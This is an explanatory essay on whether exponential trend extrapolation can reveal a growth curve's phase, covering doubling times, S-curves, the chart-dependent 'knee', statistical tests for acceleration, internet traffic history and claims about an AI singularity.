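# Can Exponential Trend Extrapolation Tell You Which Phase of a Growth Curve You Are In?

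## The question and the curves it concerns

Trend extrapolation means measuring how a quantity has grown and projecting that pattern into the future. Epidemiologists do this with case counts, demographers with populations, and engineers with computer speeds. The pattern is often close to exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by about the same factor in each equal period. Such growth always ends eventually, and sometimes it speeds up first, so people who track a growing quantity want to know which phase it is in.

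Three people could accept the same ten years of measurements, each higher than the last, and still disagree about which curve to draw beyond year ten. One might expect growth to become dramatic within a few years. Another might expect the quantity to multiply over the next decade by the same factor as it did over the past one. A third might think the series is about to level off. Each of these forecasts corresponds to a family of curves.

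### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

Suppose the observer's series runs like this (an invented series, with round numbers for convenience):

| Year | Level | Added over two years | Growth over two years | Logarithm of the level (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – | 2.000 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100% | 2.301 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 100% | 2.602 |
| 6 | 800 | 400 | 100% | 2.903 |
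| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 100% | 3.204 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 100% | 3.505 |

The growth rate is growth per unit of time as a fraction of the current level. In the table, it stays constant while the amount added doubles from row to row. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, here two years. For a constant growth rate r, the doubling time is ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693) divided by r, so the observer's r is about 0.35 per year.

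That r is the rate at an instant. Over a full year it compounds to an increase of 41%, because whatever the quantity gains in January is itself growing by February. The difference between r and the annual increase hardly matters at low rates. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the examples of a bank account that grows at 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3% and doubles in about 23. The difference is larger at high rates. Felten puts Moore's law, the rule of thumb for the speed and capacity of computers, at a doubling time of 18 months or 60% a year, which corresponds to an r of 0.46.

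The bank account also shows that exponential growth does not have to be fast or large, contrary to a common misunderstanding that the mathematician Yates (2021) points out in *The dangers of allowing exponential growth*. "Exponential" means that the growth rate stays constant, whatever its size.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples. The last column of the table rises by 0.301 in every row, so the six points lie on a straight line when plotted on this scale. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the points bend upwards, the doubling time is shrinking, and if they bend downwards, it is lengthening, even though the quantity may still be growing by a larger amount each year.

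### Three families of curve

The second colleague, who expects more of the same, has an exponential in mind:

y = a·exp(rt)

Here y is the level, t is the time, a is the level at time zero and r is the growth rate. The amount added per unit of time, y', is r·y, a constant fraction of the current level, so the doubling time is also constant.

The third colleague expects an S-curve, a curve that rises faster and faster and then slower and slower towards a ceiling L. The logistic curve is the standard example:

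y' = k·y·(1 − y/L)

Far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly an exponential with growth rate k. As y rises, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, call the bracket the damping term. The growth rate at any moment is k·(1 − y/L), so it falls from the start, and the doubling time it implies lengthens. This change is easier to see closer to the ceiling. Suppose the observer's quantity is 3,200 and k gives a doubling time of two years when nothing holds growth back. If the ceiling is 320,000, the implied doubling time is about a week longer than two years. With a ceiling of 32,000 it is 2.2 years, and with a ceiling of 6,400 it is four years. The four-year figure is only notional, because one more doubling would take the quantity to the ceiling, which a logistic curve approaches but never reaches.

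A level of 3,200 under a ceiling of 6,400 is also the turning point, where the amount added per period stops rising and starts to fall. A logistic curve always turns at half its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, another common choice, turns at about 37%. Sandberg and colleagues define S-curves more generally, allowing any damping term that starts at 1 and declines to zero at the ceiling. One of their examples has no damping until the quantity is halfway to the ceiling. Its doubling time stays constant until the turning point, so the early lengthening seen in the logistic curve is not a property of all S-curves.

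The first colleague, who expects drama, may be thinking of hyperbolic growth:

y = C/(t* − t)

C is a constant and t* is a date. The level is inversely proportional to the time left before t*, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Sixteen years before t*, the next doubling takes eight years, the one after that four, then two, then one. The level doubles infinitely many times before t*, where the formula reaches infinity. The observer's quantity rose 32-fold in ten years, which is five doublings. On a hyperbola, the first would have taken a little over five years and the last about four months, and t* would now be about four months away. In this simplest form of the curve, every doubling takes half as long as the one before, however distant t* is, whereas the damping in a logistic curve can be too slight to notice for many doublings.

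No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbola can describe one only for a while. But shrinking doubling times do not always lead to infinity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) reports "double" exponential growth in the price-performance of computing, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time on such a curve keeps getting shorter forever, but the level is finite on every date. Felten makes the same distinction in his CITP post, where he writes that a literal singularity requires doubling times to fall all the way to zero and that ordinary faster-than-exponential growth does not produce one.

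Felten goes further and writes that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed this in a comment under the post. He wrote that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. At those rates, the doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano thought growth rates might rise further, though he did not expect them to rise indefinitely. His example seems to be a counterexample to Felten's general claim, if one accepts the population estimates for remote periods, when nobody could measure growth.

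### Three things people call slowing

World population is also useful because its growth rate peaked first, its annual increase peaked later, and its total has not yet peaked. The growth rate peaked in 1963 at a little over 2% a year, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, and has since fallen by more than half, which lengthened the doubling time from roughly 30 years to roughly 77. The number of people added each year kept rising for another quarter of a century, until it peaked in the late 1980s at about 88 million. Our World in Data now puts it at 69 million. The total population is still rising, but United Nations demographers expect it to start shrinking before the end of this century.

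Someone who said in 1980 that population growth was slowing was right about the growth rate but wrong about the number of people added each year. People who disagree about whether a trend has slowed are often both right, because one means the growth rate and the other means the yearly addition.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls from the start, but the amount added per period falls only after the turning point, at half the ceiling. The level never stops rising, though the increase eventually becomes too small to measure in practice.

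The first two kinds can point in opposite directions within a few weeks. When the delta variant of Covid-19 reached the United Kingdom in 2021, the national sequencing consortium counted 2 cases for 20 March, then 18, 60, 186 and 369 in the following weekly counts that Yates gives. The weekly increase rose from 16 to 42, 126 and 183, while the ratio of each count to the previous one fell from 9 to 3.3, 3.1 and 2.0. The first ratio deserves little weight because it rests on two cases. Judged by its growth rate, delta was slowing from the beginning, yet by mid-July it made up 99% of all cases.

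### Why "which phase" needs a reference point

If the observer's quantity follows a pure exponential, the question of which phase it is in has no answer. Moving along the curve by any length of time s multiplies the level by exp(rs) and changes nothing else. In the table, the quantity goes from 1,600 to 3,200 between years 8 and 10. Counted in units of sixteen, it goes from 100 to 200, exactly as it did between years 0 and 2, so an observer could not tell from the shape of the curve which period the numbers came from. Kevin Kenny, another commenter on the CITP post, wrote that people mostly notice proportional change, and that by this measure an exponential looks the same from any point on it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said something similar about AI in a June 2025 essay quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. He wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat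 behind, "but it's one smooth curve." The knee that people see in such a curve, where it seems to turn from flat to steep, moves with the scale of the graph.

So identifying a phase requires something besides the exponential to measure against, such as a ceiling. Delta's share of sequenced cases could not exceed 100%, and on 1 May 2021 it was 12%, so the variant was early in its growth relative to that ceiling. Plus Magazine, a mathematics magazine, describes a projection for the later omicron variant made when omicron accounted for less than 2% of cases. The projected timing agreed with what a national survey later found. The forecasters knew the level at which the curve had to flatten, but they would have had no such figure available for the number of infections.

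"Phase" also has a meaning when a curve has a trend break, a date at which the growth rate changes to a new value. If the observer's quantity had doubled every four years before the table begins and every two years since, we could say it is in its fast phase. That would describe its past growth but leave open how long the fast phase will last.

The remaining possibility is a threshold that matters for reasons outside the curve. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner whose lily pads double in number every few days. When they cover less than 1% of the water, he judges it safe to leave for a few weeks. He returns to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings, a factor of 128, were enough. The size of the lake determined that he was leaving late in the pads' growth. Someone who counted the pads just as carefully on a lake of unknown size would have found the same doubling time, but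 could not have said whether seven doublings remained or thirty.

The first colleague's word "dramatic" might mean that the doubling time will shrink, which is a claim about the curve. It could equally mean that steady doubling will soon carry the quantity past some level where it starts to matter. In that case, the first and second colleagues expect the same curve and disagree only about its consequences.

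### The dispute

Some writers hold that an observer can recognise a period of acceleration from its doubling times while the curve still looks flat. Kurzweil argues that exponential growth starts almost imperceptibly and surprises only those who do not follow its trajectory. He cites the internet of the mid-1980s, which had tens of thousands of nodes. The number was doubling every year, a pace that would take it to tens of millions within ten years. Engineers at the time saw that the technology allowed only a few thousand more nodes in a year, and many doubted that the internet would ever amount to much. Similarly, Pueyo claims in *S Curves* that in the first months of Covid-19, country after country had already entered exponential growth and people were missing it.

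Others reply that early data cannot show what comes next. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the first part of an S-curve carries a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the point with curves that have the same early level and slope; one flattens at two thirds, another at 2, and another never flattens. *Maths writer/cowritter needed*, a request for a co-author on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the strongest version of the claim, that nobody can tell an exponential from an S-curve until well after the turning point.

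The sceptical argument also applies to forecasts of a slowdown. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander grants that every exponential ends but denies that this is a reason to expect it to end at the moment of analysis. Commenters on another LessWrong post, *All exponentials are eventually s-curves*, disagreed about how an honest forecaster should draw the curve. One side held that a curve without a bend leaves out half the model, since the bend is certain to come. The other replied that forecasters who draw the bend tend to put the present at the midpoint, and that if the quantity is really at 1% of its ceiling, such a curve is wrong in every way that matters.

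## Why the steep part always seems to begin now

The quantity in the observer's ten-year series doubled every two years throughout. On a linear scale, the curve stays close to the axis for the first few years and then climbs, so something seems to have changed around year six, though the growth rate did not. Anyone who redraws the chart in year 20 will get the same impression about a later year.

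### The same picture at every date

As the first section noted, moving s years along an exponential only multiplies its level:

a·exp(r(t + s)) = exp(rs) · a·exp(rt)

The factor exp(rs) does not depend on t, so relabeling the vertical axis by that factor makes the later stretch of the curve match the earlier one exactly. For the observer, the factor is 32 over ten years.

Suppose the doubling continues, and in year 20 the observer draws a second chart of the ten years up to then:

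| Years before the right-hand edge | Chart ending in year 10 | Chart ending in year 20 | Share of the chart's height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3,200 | 3% |
| 8 | 200 | 6,400 | 6% |
| 6 | 400 | 12,800 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 25,600 | 25% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 51,200 | 50% |
| 0 | 3,200 | 102,400 | 100% |

The last column determines the shape of the line, and it is the same for both charts. In both, the line climbs through the upper half of the chart in the final two years. If the second chart started at year 0 instead and were 20 centimetres tall, the whole first series, including its apparently steep rise to 3,200, would fit in the bottom 6 millimetres.

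A knee can be defined exactly for any particular chart, for instance as the point where the drawn line rises at 45 degrees, but its position depends on the chart's time span and shape as well as on the quantity. On a square chart covering W years, a quantity with growth rate r reaches this point ln(rW)/r years before the right-hand edge. The knee is at year 6.4 on a chart of years 0 to 10 and at year 14.4 on a chart of years 0 to 20, where the line at year 6.4 rises at less than 4 degrees. Making the chart twice as tall as it is wide moves either knee two years earlier.

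### Kurzweil's knee

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that the slow start of exponential growth ends at a definite point, and "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative." The blogger amitp (2005) objected that exponential curves do not have knees. The apparent knee moves when the chart's scale changes, but it is always near the right-hand edge, so it always seems recent. The post quotes the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who had already written on his own blog that if you plot the curve again in five years, the perceived knee will have moved forward by five years. This is exactly right if both charts cover the same number of years.

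One commenter defended Kurzweil by arguing that he chose the period of each graph deliberately, so those graphs do have a visible knee. They do, but Kurzweil's sentence is about what growth does to the world, which doesn't depend on the period he chose to graph.

Another commenter, Keith Duggar, corrected amitp's description of exponentials as "scale-free". Roughly, a function is scale-free if stretching the horizontal axis changes only the vertical scale, as happens with 1/x. An exponential is not scale-free, because its doubling time is a built-in unit of time. Its shape survives a shift along the axis but not a stretch. Hyperbolic growth is scale-free, since it follows 1/x with x as the time remaining until t*, but someone on a hyperbola does have a position, which can be worked out from the current doubling time.

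*The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) argues at greater length that an exponential has no objective knee. Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, drew the same exponential four times, enlarging the vertical scale each time, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He argued that nobody can define the knee rigorously, because "explosive" is a judgement, and that at most it is a level most observers would call high. An S-curve, by contrast, has a ceiling and a midpoint from which to measure.

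Modis then tried to put the knee to use after all. If people tend to notice an explosion at some typical fraction of the eventual ceiling, then the noticing itself gives a rough idea of how much growth is left. He offered three cases:

- World population stood at 2.5 billion in 1950, when in his opinion the explosion began. That is 28% of the 9 billion at which he expected it to level off. Some historians date the explosion to the middle of the seventeenth century, at around 700 million, which gives 8%.
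- For cumulative oil production in the United States, he placed the knee at 10% of the ceiling.
- For the number of transistors in Intel's processors, he used Gordon Moore's remark that five more generations would come before physical limits. Five doublings make a factor of 32, which puts the knee at about 3%.

Modis concluded that a growth curve's ceiling is less than 100 times its level at the knee. Kurzweil's trend line gives supercomputers about 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045, the year in which he expects the singularity. Modis therefore put the final limit below 10²⁵, while Kurzweil forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

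There is good reason to doubt this rule. Modis picked the knees by eye, just after showing that the eye is unreliable here, and moving the start of the population explosion by three centuries changed his answer from 28% to 8%. When he applied the rule to the intervals between milestones in the history of the universe, it put the next milestone 13.4 years after 1995, while his fitted S-curve put it 38 years after. He considered this good agreement, given how crude the methods were.

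The estimated position on the curve also depends on which ceiling is used. Modis holds that every real exponential is part of a logistic curve. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but described computing as a series of them, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He argued that as each technology approached its limits, the pressure to find another increased. If he is right, the 3% for transistors measures the distance to the ceiling of flat chips and does not imply a bound on all computing after 2045.

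### A threshold outside the curve

A commenter named Mark, under amitp's post, suggested a more charitable reading of Kurzweil: the knee might be when the quantity begins to affect the daily life of most people, at least in the developed world. Computing would have reached it in the 1970s, when people started paying $100 for calculators that plugged into the wall. The internet would have reached it between the first magazine covers about the "information superhighway" and the year 2000. Mark conceded that this point eludes formal definition, which makes it an unreliable basis for predictions. Its advantage over the knee on a chart is that redrawing the chart does not move it.

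A French children's riddle, related to Kurzweil's lake, has a much sharper threshold. Another commenter retells it and credits Meadows and colleagues (1972). Water lilies on a pond double in area every day and will smother it in 30 days. The owner decides to leave them alone until they cover half the pond, which happens on the 29th day and leaves one day to save it.

The earlier thresholds also come late:

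| Share of the pond | When the lilies pass it | Time left until the pond is full |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | between day 23 and day 24 | 6.6 days |
| 10% | between day 26 and day 27 | 3.3 days |
| 50% | day 29 | 1 day |

The lilies therefore cover less than 1% of the water for more than three quarters of the month. Anything that grows exponentially towards a known limit needs the same number of doublings to get from a given percentage of that limit to the limit itself. A quantity that doubles every two years reaches 1% of its limit about 13 years before it reaches the limit, and 10% between six and seven years before.

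If the owner needs four days to find somebody with a boat, the last safe day to start looking is day 26, when the lilies cover 6% of the pond. That date could reasonably be called a knee. It depends on the doubling time, the size of the pond and the four days, but not on how the graph is drawn. Misjudging the pond's size also changes it fairly little. A pond twice as large as the owner thought fills one day later, and one a thousand times as large fills about ten days later.

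The riddle assumes that the lilies grow unhindered until they cover the pond. On a logistic curve with the same early growth, crowding would slow them down. They would reach half the pond on day 30 instead of day 29, and 99% only between day 36 and day 37. On day 24, the two versions would differ by a few hundredths of a percent of the pond's area. An owner who counts leaves that day can estimate well when the lilies will become a nuisance, but only poorly when they will have covered the pond.

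### Why people guess too low

People tend to underestimate where exponential growth leads even when they have the numbers in front of them, a tendency known as exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed subjects a growing index of pollution, either as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to estimate a later value by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of the subjects to give less than 10% of the correct value. The faster the growth, the worse the underestimate. Neither explaining exponential growth to the subjects beforehand nor their everyday experience with growth processes helped.

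An answer at 10% of the correct value is 3.3 doublings short. A pond owner who underestimates by that much would expect the lilies to cover on day 30 roughly what they had already covered by day 26 or 27. Such underestimates probably contribute to the feeling that the steep part has just begun. Someone who expects less than steady doubling will find each new measurement higher than expected, and may conclude that the growth rate has risen when it has not changed.

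Part of the difficulty seems to come from how growth rates are expressed. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested this in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020). Their subjects considered a country with 974 cases of a disease. Without countermeasures, cases would grow by 26% a day and reach about a million after 30 days. With countermeasures, they would grow by 9% a day and reach about 13,000. Some subjects saw the growth rates as percentages, and others saw them as doubling times of three and eight days. Most subjects drastically underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent, but those who saw doubling times underestimated the number by less.

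People may do better with doubling times than with daily growth rates because the arithmetic is easier. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in thirty days, which multiplies them by roughly a thousand. Some people can work that out in their heads, but hardly anyone can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power. Schonger and Sele got a still better result by asking how much time the countermeasures would gain, which the median subject answered correctly. Ten doublings take 30 days at the fast rate and 80 days at the slow one, so the gain is 50 days, and no step involves a large number.

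These subjects knew the growth rate and could assume it would stay constant. An observer with real data has to estimate the doubling time first, and can't be sure it won't change.

### Standing on the curve

Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution*, a 2015 post on his blog Wait But Why, includes a well-known drawing of the observer's position. A stick figure stands on a graph of human progress over time, on the flat stretch just before the line turns almost straight up. Urban asks what it would feel like to stand there. He then redraws the graph without anything to the right of the figure and answers that it would probably feel quite normal.

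The second drawing shows what the person in it can know, while the steep rise in the first is a forecast. Urban thought that progress was accelerating, but steady doubling produces the same picture. If the observer extends the chart five doublings past the present, the present lies at 3% of its height, whether the present is year 0 or year 10.

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) says that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true at every point on an exponential, so the view is no evidence about 2025 in particular. Yet the essay opens by announcing that "the takeoff has started", and a pure exponential has no takeoff because its growth rate never changes. Altman does give separate reasons to expect the growth rate to change, such as AI that speeds up AI research and robots that build more robots. If these feedback loops raised the growth rate, the line would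 bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale. They need their own evidence, though, because the smooth curve doesn't support them.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi replied that if the takeoff had started, the current lack of weirdness was the "calm before the storm," or perhaps just "how exponentials work." The first explanation implies a change in the growth rate, but the second does not require one, because the past looks calm from every date on an exponential.

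Altman went further a year later, in July 2026, when he told Morse (2026) in *How to Start a Startup*, an episode of the podcast Relentless, that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he added, "This is the moment." The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he also said AI had advanced along an exponential curve on which no single moment stands out as the tipping point. He nevertheless called the present one of those "decisive periods where the curve can go one way or another", like the time when OpenAI started ten years earlier.

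These two claims can be consistent if the decisive part lies outside the curve. In the same interview, Altman described the current fight as one between AI authoritarianism and liberty, and people can face a momentous choice about who controls a technology while its growth rate stays the same. But he also said that the curve itself can go one way or another. That implies the trend could break, in which case we can't predict what comes next from how smooth it has been. "This is the moment" is harder to reconcile, because an exponential without a tipping point gives no reason to pick July 2026, and Altman would have to name some other reason for that date.

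In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that none of the executives who use the word "singularity" have defined it, as far as he knows. Without a definition, people can treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes about Altman's gradual version.

A real threshold could still be hard to notice. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the event horizon without noticing any change. The comparison works because the event horizon still has a definite location, which a physicist could calculate from the black hole's mass.

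The closest thing to such a location in this debate may be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own better successor without a human directing the work. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, calls it a threshold that can in principle be checked, because a system is either doing this or not. In practice, people already describe it as a matter of degree. Altman's essay describes a "larval version", and Bostrom sees the "first stirrings". To use it as the pond owner uses the bank, one would first have to say how much of the work a system must do without people before it counts.

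## Measuring the doubling time and testing whether it is changing

Any two readings from the observer's invented series give the same doubling time. Real readings scatter, and two of them can give almost any answer. The internet traffic of the University of Waterloo in Canada is a good example. Two researchers at AT&T Labs, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, list how many megabytes a day the university received in the busiest month of each school term:

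| Year | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 453 (8.82) | 541 (9.08) | 648 (9.34) |
| 1994 | 977 (9.93) | 1,377 (10.43) | 2,098 (11.03) |
| 1995 | 2,285 (11.16) | 3,229 (11.66) | 6,000 (12.55) |
| 1996 | 7,229 (12.82) | 7,823 (12.93) | 10,962 (13.42) |
| 1997 | 11,463 (13.48) | 12,087 (13.56) | 24,621 (14.59) |
| 1998 | 24,676 (14.59) | – | – |

The numbers in brackets are base-2 logarithms. The doubling time ranges from four to twenty months, depending on which pair of readings you use.

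### From readings to a doubling time

Once the observer has chosen a series, the next step is to take the base-2 logarithm of every reading, z = log₂ y. Each doubling adds exactly 1 to z, so the logarithms count doublings. Then comes a straight line, z = a + b·t, fitted by least squares: a and b take the values that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. The slope is

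b = Σ(t − t̄)(z − z̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and z̄ are the averages of t and z. With t in years, b is the number of doublings per year, 1/b is the doubling time and b·ln 2 is the growth rate r.

For Waterloo's sixteen readings, b is 1.21 doublings per year, a doubling time of ten months. A typical reading lies about a quarter of a doubling, or 20%, above or below the line. This scatter gives the slope a standard error (the typical size of the error produced by chance) of 0.04. Five years of noisy data therefore determine the average growth rate to within a few percent.

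To find out whether growth was speeding up or slowing down, the observer adds a squared term:

z = a + b·u + c·u²

Here u is time measured from the middle of the window. The slope at time u is b + 2cu, so it changes by 2cT over a window of length T. The line bends upwards if c is positive and downwards if c is negative.

At Waterloo the slope changes by −0.54 doublings per year over the five years, with a standard error of 0.29. Taken at face value, this estimate means the doubling time lengthened from eight months to thirteen. But it is less than two standard errors from zero, and scatter around a straight line would produce a change at least that large about one time in twelve. The same test on the data through July 1997 gives −0.70 with a standard error of 0.35, which looks a little more like a slowdown, yet traffic doubled over the next four months.

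### Why a bend is harder to see than a slope

Suppose that n evenly spaced readings cover a span of T years, and that each strays from the true line by independent noise with standard deviation s, measured in doublings. For large n, the standard errors are

slope: s·√(12/n)/T

change in slope across the window: 2s·√(180/n)/T

Both follow from the least-squares rule that a coefficient's variance is s² divided by the product of n and the variance of the variable it multiplies. For evenly spaced times, u has variance T²/12 and u² has variance T⁴/180. The second error is always 2√15 (about 7.7) times the first.

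Suppose an observer takes twelve quarterly readings over three years, with noise of 0.3 doublings (close to Waterloo's), and the true doubling time is one year. The error in the estimated growth rate is 0.1 doublings per year, or about 10%. The error in the estimated change in growth rate over the three years is 0.77 doublings per year, or 77% of the growth rate.

If the growth rate tripled during those three years, from 0.5 to 1.5 doublings per year, the doubling time would fall from two years to eight months. Yet the change would amount to only 1.3 standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect it about one time in four. The change is hard to detect because it bends the curve only slightly. Three years at one doubling per year raise the line by three doublings, which is far more than the noise. A tripling of the growth rate makes the middle of the curve sag below a straight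 line between its ends by only 0.375 doublings, hardly more than the noise in a single reading.

More readings help, and a longer span helps more:

| Span | Readings | Error of the slope | Error of its change across the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 3 years | 48 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 6 years | 24 | 0.035 | 0.27 |
| 12 years | 48 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

Taking 48 readings over three years halves the errors, while spreading them over twelve years divides the errors by eight. A longer period also gives a steady change in the growth rate more time to accumulate. If the growth rate rises each year by a third of a doubling per year, the change is 1.3 standard errors after three years and more than seven after six.

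These standard errors are probably too small, because real noise is rarely independent. A meter that reads high this quarter will probably read high next quarter too. If half of each error carries over to the following reading, both standard errors grow by a factor of roughly 1.7 in a long series. The squared term only describes a growth rate that changes steadily. It can miss a sudden jump entirely, so searching for a break at an unknown date needs a different method.

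### Choices that bend the line

However, a longer window gives the definitions and instruments more time to change. Several other choices can also make steady growth appear to speed up or slow down, or hide a real change in the growth rate.

Measuring a doubling time starts with choosing what to count. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports two growth rates for the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, between May 1996 and February 2001. Traffic grew by 88% a year and capacity by 165%, which correspond to doubling times of 13 months and eight and a half months. Both rates are correct, but someone who wants to know how fast use of a network is growing should fit the trend to traffic rather than capacity.

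Peak and total traffic can differ just as much. When JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, its daily traffic rose by less than a third, according to the volumes cited in *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). Peak usage suggested that traffic had doubled along with capacity, because JANET reported in its press release that afternoon usage had already passed 80 of the 90 megabits per second available.

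Running totals distort growth rates at both ends of a series. Suppose new cases double every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The running totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, so the total triples in the first year, then grows by factors of 2.3, 2.1 and 2.07. A bend test would find a slowdown that isn't there. If new cases then stay at 16 a year, the total still grows by 52%, 34% and 25%, so growth in new cases appears to slow gradually when it has actually stopped. Each total also contains all the earlier errors, so the assumption of independent noise fails. New amounts per period are the better input unless the question is about the accumulated total.

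When quantities grow at different constant rates, the growth rate of their total rises. At the end of 1997, voice lines made up 45% of the bandwidth of American long-distance networks and were growing by 10% a year, according to the slides *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002). Private lines and similar data networks made up another 45% and were growing by 40%, while the internet made up 10% and was growing by 100%. If each kept to its own rate, the total would grow by 33% in the first year and 51% in the fourth. This acceleration would be real, but it would come from the internet's rising share of the total, not from any component speeding up. It would stop once the internet made up nearly all of the total.

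Counting only records, such as the fastest computer so far, measures the frontier rather than typical performance. Records tend to be lucky readings, and the more attempts there are, the luckier the best one tends to be. With a spread of 0.3 doublings, the best of ten attempts is on average 0.46 doublings above the typical attempt. So if the number of attempts per year rises from one to ten, the yearly best rises by almost half a doubling on average, even if the underlying quality doesn't improve.

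The measured doubling time can also depend heavily on the start date. Waterloo's traffic doubled between July and November 1997, which gives a doubling time of four months, but it did not grow at all in the following four months. Starting from November 1995, after a steep rise, traffic took twenty months to double. Nick (2010), a contributor to the mailing list of the North American network operators, recalled that most networks in those years had occasional bursts of up to 100% within 100 days. He added that the second derivative of a growth curve is usually much bumpier than the first. An observer can guard against a misleading start date by fixing it before looking at the result, or by moving it and checking whether the conclusion holds.

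A change in the measurement method can distort the result most. The earlier example had twelve quarterly readings with a true doubling time of one year. Without noise, but with a wider definition that doubles every figure after the ninth reading, the squared-term fit shows the growth rate rising from 0.4 to 2.3 doublings per year, so the doubling time appears to fall from two and a half years to five months. If the definition had changed after the third reading instead, the same fit would show a sharp slowdown. The remedy is to measure some periods both ways and rescale or, if that isn't possible, to fit each stretch separately.

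### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated, "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days," which is growth by a factor of 12.5 a year. The news agency AP reported this that week as the government's own finding, but the department had taken it from a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which cited UUNET, a large carrier owned by WorldCom.

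Growth of that kind had really happened, though it was over by then. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the traffic on American internet backbones, the long-distance lines between local networks, and Odlyzko later extended their table to 2002:

| December of | Terabytes per month | Doublings since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
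| 1994 | 16.3 | 1.0 |
| 1995 | unknown | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 6.5 (in two years) |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1.1 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 1.0 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 1.1 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 1.0 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 1.0 |

(The last column uses the middle of each range.)

The first five figures come from NSFNET, the backbone funded by the National Science Foundation, whose traffic was well metered. They lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1.01 doublings per year (standard error 0.02), and the bend test shows no clear bend (−0.16, with an error of 0.12). An observer at the end of 1994 knew the past growth rate to within 2% and could have expected traffic to quadruple over the next two years, but it grew by a factor of about 92.

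That is a doubling every 112 days, so the famous figure fits 1995 and 1996 quite well. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the spurt to millions of new users and to web browsers, which made the internet easier to use and filled it with pictures. A trend line fitted to traffic from 1990 to 1994 contains no information about browsers. It could show how fast traffic had grown and that the growth rate had not clearly changed, but not why traffic had grown at that rate or whether the causes would last.

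The jump also came exactly when the method of measurement changed. NSFNET gave way to private carriers, which published little, and CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, remarked in its slides that there had been no real data since 1995. The change of method probably doesn't account for most of the jump. If NSFNET's meters had missed half of all American traffic in 1994, traffic would have grown by a factor of 46 instead of 92, which still means a doubling every 132 days. Network engineers who had worked at large carriers also remembered the jump, and told Odlyzko in 2010 that it hit suddenly and unexpectedly (Odlyzko (2010), *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*).

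The size of the spurt is less certain than its existence. Coffman and Odlyzko's method gives 1,800 terabytes a month for the middle of 1996, more than their table lists for that December. According to a guide to networks by Caslon, Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, doubted that traffic had ever grown by even 300 to 400% a year. The number of computers connected to the internet showed no spurt. It roughly quadrupled between October 1994 and January 1997, doubling every 13 months, as it did in most years before and after.

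For the end of 1997, Coffman and Odlyzko checked the traffic in three ways:

- About 20 million home accounts were online for some 25 hours a month and downloaded about 5 kilobits per second. That makes roughly 1,000 terabytes a month, and since offices had more computers than homes, the total should be at least twice as high.
- The public exchange points, where carriers pass traffic to each other, handled 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that this was 30% of the total, which gives 4,000.
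- The carrier MCI reported 170 terabytes a week and had an estimated 20 to 30% of the market, which gives 2,500 to 3,700.

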